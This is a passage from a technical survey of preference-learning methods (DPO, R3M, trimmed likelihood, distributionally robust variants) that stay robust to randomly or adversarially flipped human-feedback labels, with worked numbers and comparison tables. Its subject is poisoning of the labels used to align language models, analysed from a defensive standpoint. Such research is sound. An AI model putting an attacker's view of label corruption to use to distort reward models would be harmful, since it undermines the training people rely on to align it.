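ℓ(g) − g × q/(1 − 2q).

The correction therefore adds a bonus for agreeing strongly with every recorded label, true or false. The bonus offsets the shrinkage because most labels are true. But if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so if each response had its own separate reward, the rewards would grow without bound. The method depends on pairs sharing features and on a limit to the size of the parameters, which the theory assumes.

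Label smoothing, a common alternative, uses the loss (1 − q)ℓ(g) + qℓ(−g), which moves the estimate in the wrong direction, from 1.05 to 0.59 in the example. Maximising the likelihood of the flipped labels instead gives the loss −log[(1 − q)σ(g) + qσ(−g)], where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object, the average of this loss differs from the clean loss, but for a single pair its minimum is still at the right gap of 2.20. It also never exceeds −log q, which limits the influence of any one label, but it isn't convex.

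Their main theorem bounds the error in the parameters of a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. If the comparisons vary in every feature direction, this error is at most of order

√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2q)√v),

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, v the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction, and γ the smallest slope of σ over the permitted gaps. These parameters determine the implicit reward, so the theorem bounds the reward itself, provided that the true reward has the assumed form. The error vanishes as the data grow. Flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2q), so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at q = 0.2 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4.

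As in maximum-entropy IRL, the bound is weaker when raters are very consistent, and at 99.9 per cent agreement it is 250 times looser than at an even split. A second theorem bounds regret in terms of the parameter error, provided that the reference model's responses cover the feature space.

In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40 per cent of the labels on 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so smoothing helped in that setting. On real dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, the corrected loss with q = 0.1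 gave better win rates than DPO or smoothing. These scores evaluate the policy and do not measure the error in its implicit reward.

### A separate error term for every comparison

The correction fails when the flips aren't random. If an adversary may have flipped up to 20 per cent of the labels and the recorded share of A is 74 per cent, the true share could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, which puts the true reward gap between 0.16 and 2.75.

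Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow for errors that follow no fixed pattern. Their method, R3M, gives comparison i its own error term δᵢ, so that the probability of the recorded label is σ(gᵢ + δᵢ). It fits the reward and the error terms together by minimising

the sum over i of −log σ(gᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

The penalty λ keeps most of the error terms at zero. For a given reward, the optimal error term is δᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ), which is positive only if the reward does not support the label strongly enough. Substituting this back gives the ordinary logistic loss with its slope capped at λ. This limits the influence of labels that the reward strongly contradicts, for which the slope could otherwise approach 1.

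With λ = 0.3 and a recorded share of 74 per cent, R3M estimates a gap of 2.14, close to the true 2.20. But if the labels are clean and the recorded share is 90 per cent, the same λ gives 3.37, because R3M treats some ordinary disagreement between raters as error. The right λ therefore depends on how many labels are false, much as the flip correction depends on q.

The paper's theorem bounds the average squared error of the reward gaps over the recorded comparisons. When a share η of the comparisons is contaminated and data is plentiful, the bound is 16η/γ². Since γ is at most 1/4, the bound is at least 256η. The theorem also assumes that the rewards and the true error terms are bounded. This excludes an adversary who dictates a label with certainty, since that would require an infinite error term.

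More seriously, the theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in a formula that divides the log-likelihood by n, which corresponds to λ = 1 above. At this value every fitted error term is zero, so R3M is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary fit tolerates a few errors, but it doesn't show that the error terms help.

The evidence that they help comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, with three kinds of label noise at three levels each, and it achieved a higher return than the ordinary fit in 26 of the 27 settings. The hardest noise flipped the comparisons with the largest true reward differences. When it affected about a quarter of the labels, R3M reached only 16 to 26 per cent of the return obtained with the true reward, compared with 8 to 21 per cent for the ordinary fit.

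They also trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons without adding noise, and used another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to judge the responses. R3M raised the win rate against the initial model from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent on summaries. It assigned positive error terms to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels. Claude's judgments matched these labels less often than they matched the rest, which suggests that many of them were mistakes.

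### Trimming and the need for coverage

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects the finished data set and alters a share η of the comparisons. The attacker can change the labels, the trajectories, or both. The learner must know η. Using an approach from robust statistics, it picks the reward and the subset of 1 − η of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. The algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that are most likely under the current reward and refitting the reward. Because altered trajectories could mislead this procedure, the algorithm first filters out comparisons with outlying features.

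How much the method can guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the features that matter. Under uniform coverage, the feature differences vary by at least a minimum amount ξ in every direction, after scaling. The error in the reward parameters is then of order

η × exp(√log(1/η)),

which is slightly worse than proportional to η. This is a worst-case bound on the reward under deliberate corruption, which few methods offer. It is possible because the theorem limits the size of the reward and the features. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the features. The corresponding bound on regret also includes the factor (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ for tasks of H steps, so it is very loose for long tasks.

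The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5η. Suppose the two options differ in the quality of their medical advice in only 4 per cent of comparisons. An attacker who controls 2 per cent of all labels can control half the evidence on medical advice. If the medical feature differs by 1 in those comparisons and by 0 elsewhere, and features have length at most 1, then ξ is at most 0.04, so η can be at most 0.8 per cent for the theorem to apply.

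With weaker coverage, the fitted reward may be far from the true one. The learner then keeps every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and looks for a policy that does well compared with a reference policy under the least favourable of these rewards. If the data cover the directions needed to evaluate a good policy, the regret is of order η^(1/4). A more efficient algorithm achieves regret of order √η under a different condition on the average features of that policy. For η = 0.01, the two rates are 0.32 and 0.10, ignoring constants. Neither result bounds the reward error. The experiments so far are preliminary simulations in a grid world.

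### Attacks on feedback during learning

In online learning, the policy determines which behaviour the raters see next, so a false label can also affect what data the learner collects. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that acts for K episodes and gets one label per episode, which compares its latest trajectory with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each true label and can flip at most C of them.

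A false label does the most damage when the learner has little data about the feature it concerns. The method therefore measures the uncertainty u of each comparison before seeing its label, and weights the comparison by min(1, χ/u), where χ is a chosen threshold. If χ = 0.1 and u = 1, the label counts for a tenth of its usual weight. This limits how far the C flipped labels can shift the estimate, and the learner widens its confidence set for the reward by χC to allow for that shift. It then acts on the most optimistic reward in the set.

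The aim is to maximise the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the return over the worst share α of trajectories. With a linear reward and known transition probabilities, the total regret is at most of order

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the preference probability. If C = ηK, the second term adds dη/(κα) per episode, which never goes away. Concentrating on the worst tenth of outcomes makes this term ten times larger than it would be for average return, because errors on those few trajectories count ten times as much. The confidence set also limits the reward error, but only tightly in the directions the learner has explored.

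Ni and Lai tested four attacks on a two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped labels. Their method had a total regret of 2,603 to 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for the flips but gave every label full weight. A third version, which ignored possible corruption, sometimes had lower regret because its confidence set was smaller. With 80 flips, however, that set excluded the true reward in every trial, so low regret was not evidence that this version had learned the right reward.

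They contrast their setting with earlier work on online attacks, in which the learner can request repeated labels on the same trajectory and the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels on each one. Repeated labelling is a strong defence against these attacks. If the attacker can flip at most 5 labels per trajectory, the error in the recorded share is at most 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 1,000. Repetition does not help if the attacker can flip a fixed share of the labels.

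### Preparing for different prompts and preferences

The distributionally robust methods are designed for changes after training, such as new users with different tastes. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimises the worst-case DPO loss over an ambiguity set of distributions near the data distribution. The set covers the prompt, both responses and the label jointly, so it can include a population with different preferences about the same responses.

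They use two kinds of ball. For a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, the worst-case distribution weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ means stronger reweighting. Suppose the model gives the better response a 90 per cent chance of being preferred in every pair, and 5 per cent of the labels contradict it. With τ = 1, a contradicting label gets nine times the weight of an agreeing one, and the contradicting labels get 32 per cent of the total weight. If those labels are false, the method amplifies them more than sixfold. The tests on standard benchmarks used τ of 0.1 or less, which would amplify them far more at the same losses.

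For the Wasserstein ball, the practical algorithm penalizes how quickly the loss changes as the data change, without changing the weight of each label. This approximation is for small changes, and a label can't change by a small amount, so the penalty is better suited to small changes in the text than to false labels.

The theorems bound the distance between the learned policy parameters and the robust optimum, which is the solution the method would find with unlimited data from the same source. With n comparisons, this distance shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. The robust optimum can itself be far from the true reward. The theorems also require good coverage under every distribution in the ball.

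Xu and colleagues tested shifts in preferences, not false labels. Both robust versions of DPO performed better than standard DPO when GPT-2 was trained on labels that mostly rewarded fear and then evaluated on anger. On general benchmarks, the KL version raised the instruction-following score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.55 to 0.74. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the mathematics score from 0.03 to at least 0.22 but lowered a multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less.

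Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation balls for reward estimation, policy optimisation and DPO. The adversary can reweight recorded comparisons in reward estimation and DPO, and prompts in policy optimisation, but it can't add new text or labels. The worst-case reweighting of comparisons moves a share ε of the total weight from those with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. With ε = 0.2, a single comparison in each training batch gets over a fifth of the weight. If 5 per cent of labels are false, a batch of 64 contains at least one false label 96 per cent of the time, and that label is likely to have a high loss under a reasonably accurate model.

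Their theorems show that training gets close to the smallest worst-case loss or, for policy optimisation, the largest worst-case value, but they don't bound the reward error. For a reward model based on Gemma 2B, average accuracy on a preference benchmark rose from 72.3 to 72.9 per cent at ε = 0.2, then fell to 61.0 at 0.4 and 46.4 at 1. At ε = 1, each training step depends entirely on the comparison with the highest loss. For robust DPO, accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data instead rose steadily from 60.9 per cent to 64.5 at ε = 1. A large radius therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but the experiments included no deliberately false labels.

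*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) starts from a trained reward model. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and the learner adjusts the policy so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards. Because this is a regression with squared error, its bounds avoid the factor in DPO's bounds that grows exponentially with the size of the reward. The ambiguity set covers prompts and response pairs, so the method does not correct a reward model that false labels have already distorted. Sahu and Wells prove that the squared parameter error shrinks as d/n, so halving the distance to the robust optimum takes only 4 times the data. They also show that the methods of Xu and colleagues achieve the same rate.

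Some methods described as distributionally robust do not give more weight to high losses. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) addresses flipped labels with an extra parameter that controls how much each pair counts. To reduce the influence of false labels, such weights must favour pairs that the model already fits well, the opposite of the KL weighting. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels as a limitation of robust DPO, as well as distances between texts that may not match what people consider similar.

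### Worst-case regret over nearby rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the learned reward itself as uncertain. For each prompt, an adversary can change the learned rewards of the possible responses by a total of at most ε. The policy minimises its worst-case regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same altered reward.

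Suppose the learned rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, and ε = 2. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward ignores the learned ranking and picks each response half the time, because the adversary always lowers the reward of the more likely one. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret picks A 75 per cent of the time. Its regret is 0.75 whether the adversary adds 2 to B, making the rewards 1 and 2, or adds 2 to A, making them 3 and 0. The even split has a worst-case regret of 1.5. When ε is below 1, the adversary can't reverse the ranking, and both methods always pick A.

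When there are many responses, the worst adversary raises the reward of a single response that has a high learned reward but a low probability under the policy. The practical algorithm approximates this by adding a bonus to the reward during training. The experiments used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. The highest score under that model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms and 0.79 for the version that maximises worst-case reward.

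This approach can be combined with a method that bounds the reward error. In the example with 20 per cent random flips, the estimated gap of 1.05 was 1.15 too small, so ε = 1.15 is just enough for the ambiguity set to include a reward with the true gap. The resulting bound on regret would then hold for the true reward. But the user has to choose ε by some other means, and cannot tell from a reward model trained on hostile labels how large it should be.

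### Whether hostile labels lose or gain influence

The table compares the methods on what they assume, what their theory bounds and what happens to false labels from a minority.

| Method | Must be known | What the theory bounds | False labels from a minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip correction | Flip rate | Reward error, with good coverage | Corrected if random |
| R3M | Suitable penalty | Average reward error, but only for the ordinary fit | Influence capped |
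| Trimmed likelihood | η | Reward error with uniform coverage, otherwise regret | Mostly discarded if they contradict the rest |
| Uncertainty weights (Ni and Lai) | Limit on the number of flips | Regret, and reward error in explored directions | Influence capped |
| KL and Wasserstein DPO | Radius | Distance to the robust optimum | KL amplifies them; Wasserstein leaves their weight unchanged |
| Total variation methods | Radius | Worst-case loss or value | Amplified in reward estimation and DPO |
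| Relative-reward regression | Radius and a reward model | Policy parameter error | Already in the reward model |
| Worst-case regret | Distance from learned to true reward | Regret | Covered only if the radius is large enough |

Even methods that reduce the influence of suspicious labels don't always reduce the worst-case reward error. The last column below gives the largest error possible if an adversary chose which labels to flip. It again assumes a recorded share of 74 per cent, with many labels and at most 20 per cent of them false.

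| Method | Estimated gap | Error after random flips | Largest error after hostile flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Flip correction | 2.20 | 0 | 2.04 |
| R3M with λ = 0.3 | 2.14 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Trimming 20 per cent | 2.51 | 0.32 | 2.35 |
| DRO, total variation radius 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.04 | 2.59 |
| Midpoint of the possible gaps | 1.46 | 0.74 | 1.30 |

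The flip correction, R3M and trimming do badly when an adversary adds votes for the winner, because they assume that most false labels favour the loser, as they do when flips are random. DRO, which guards against prediction loss rather than error in the gap, has the largest worst-case error. In the last column, the ordinary fit does better than all the robust methods and is second only to the midpoint.

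A single pair is the hardest case because no other data can contradict the false labels. Suppose raters also compare A and B with a third response, C, and the estimated gaps are 2.20 between A and C and 0 between C and B. The gap between A and B should then be 2.20, not the 1.05 estimated from direct comparison. The discrepancy of 1.15 shows that some labels are false, although three pairs aren't enough to tell which. If comparisons with a fourth response, D, also imply a gap of 2.20, the direct comparison is probably the corrupted one. An attacker would then have to corrupt all three routes consistently to hide the change.
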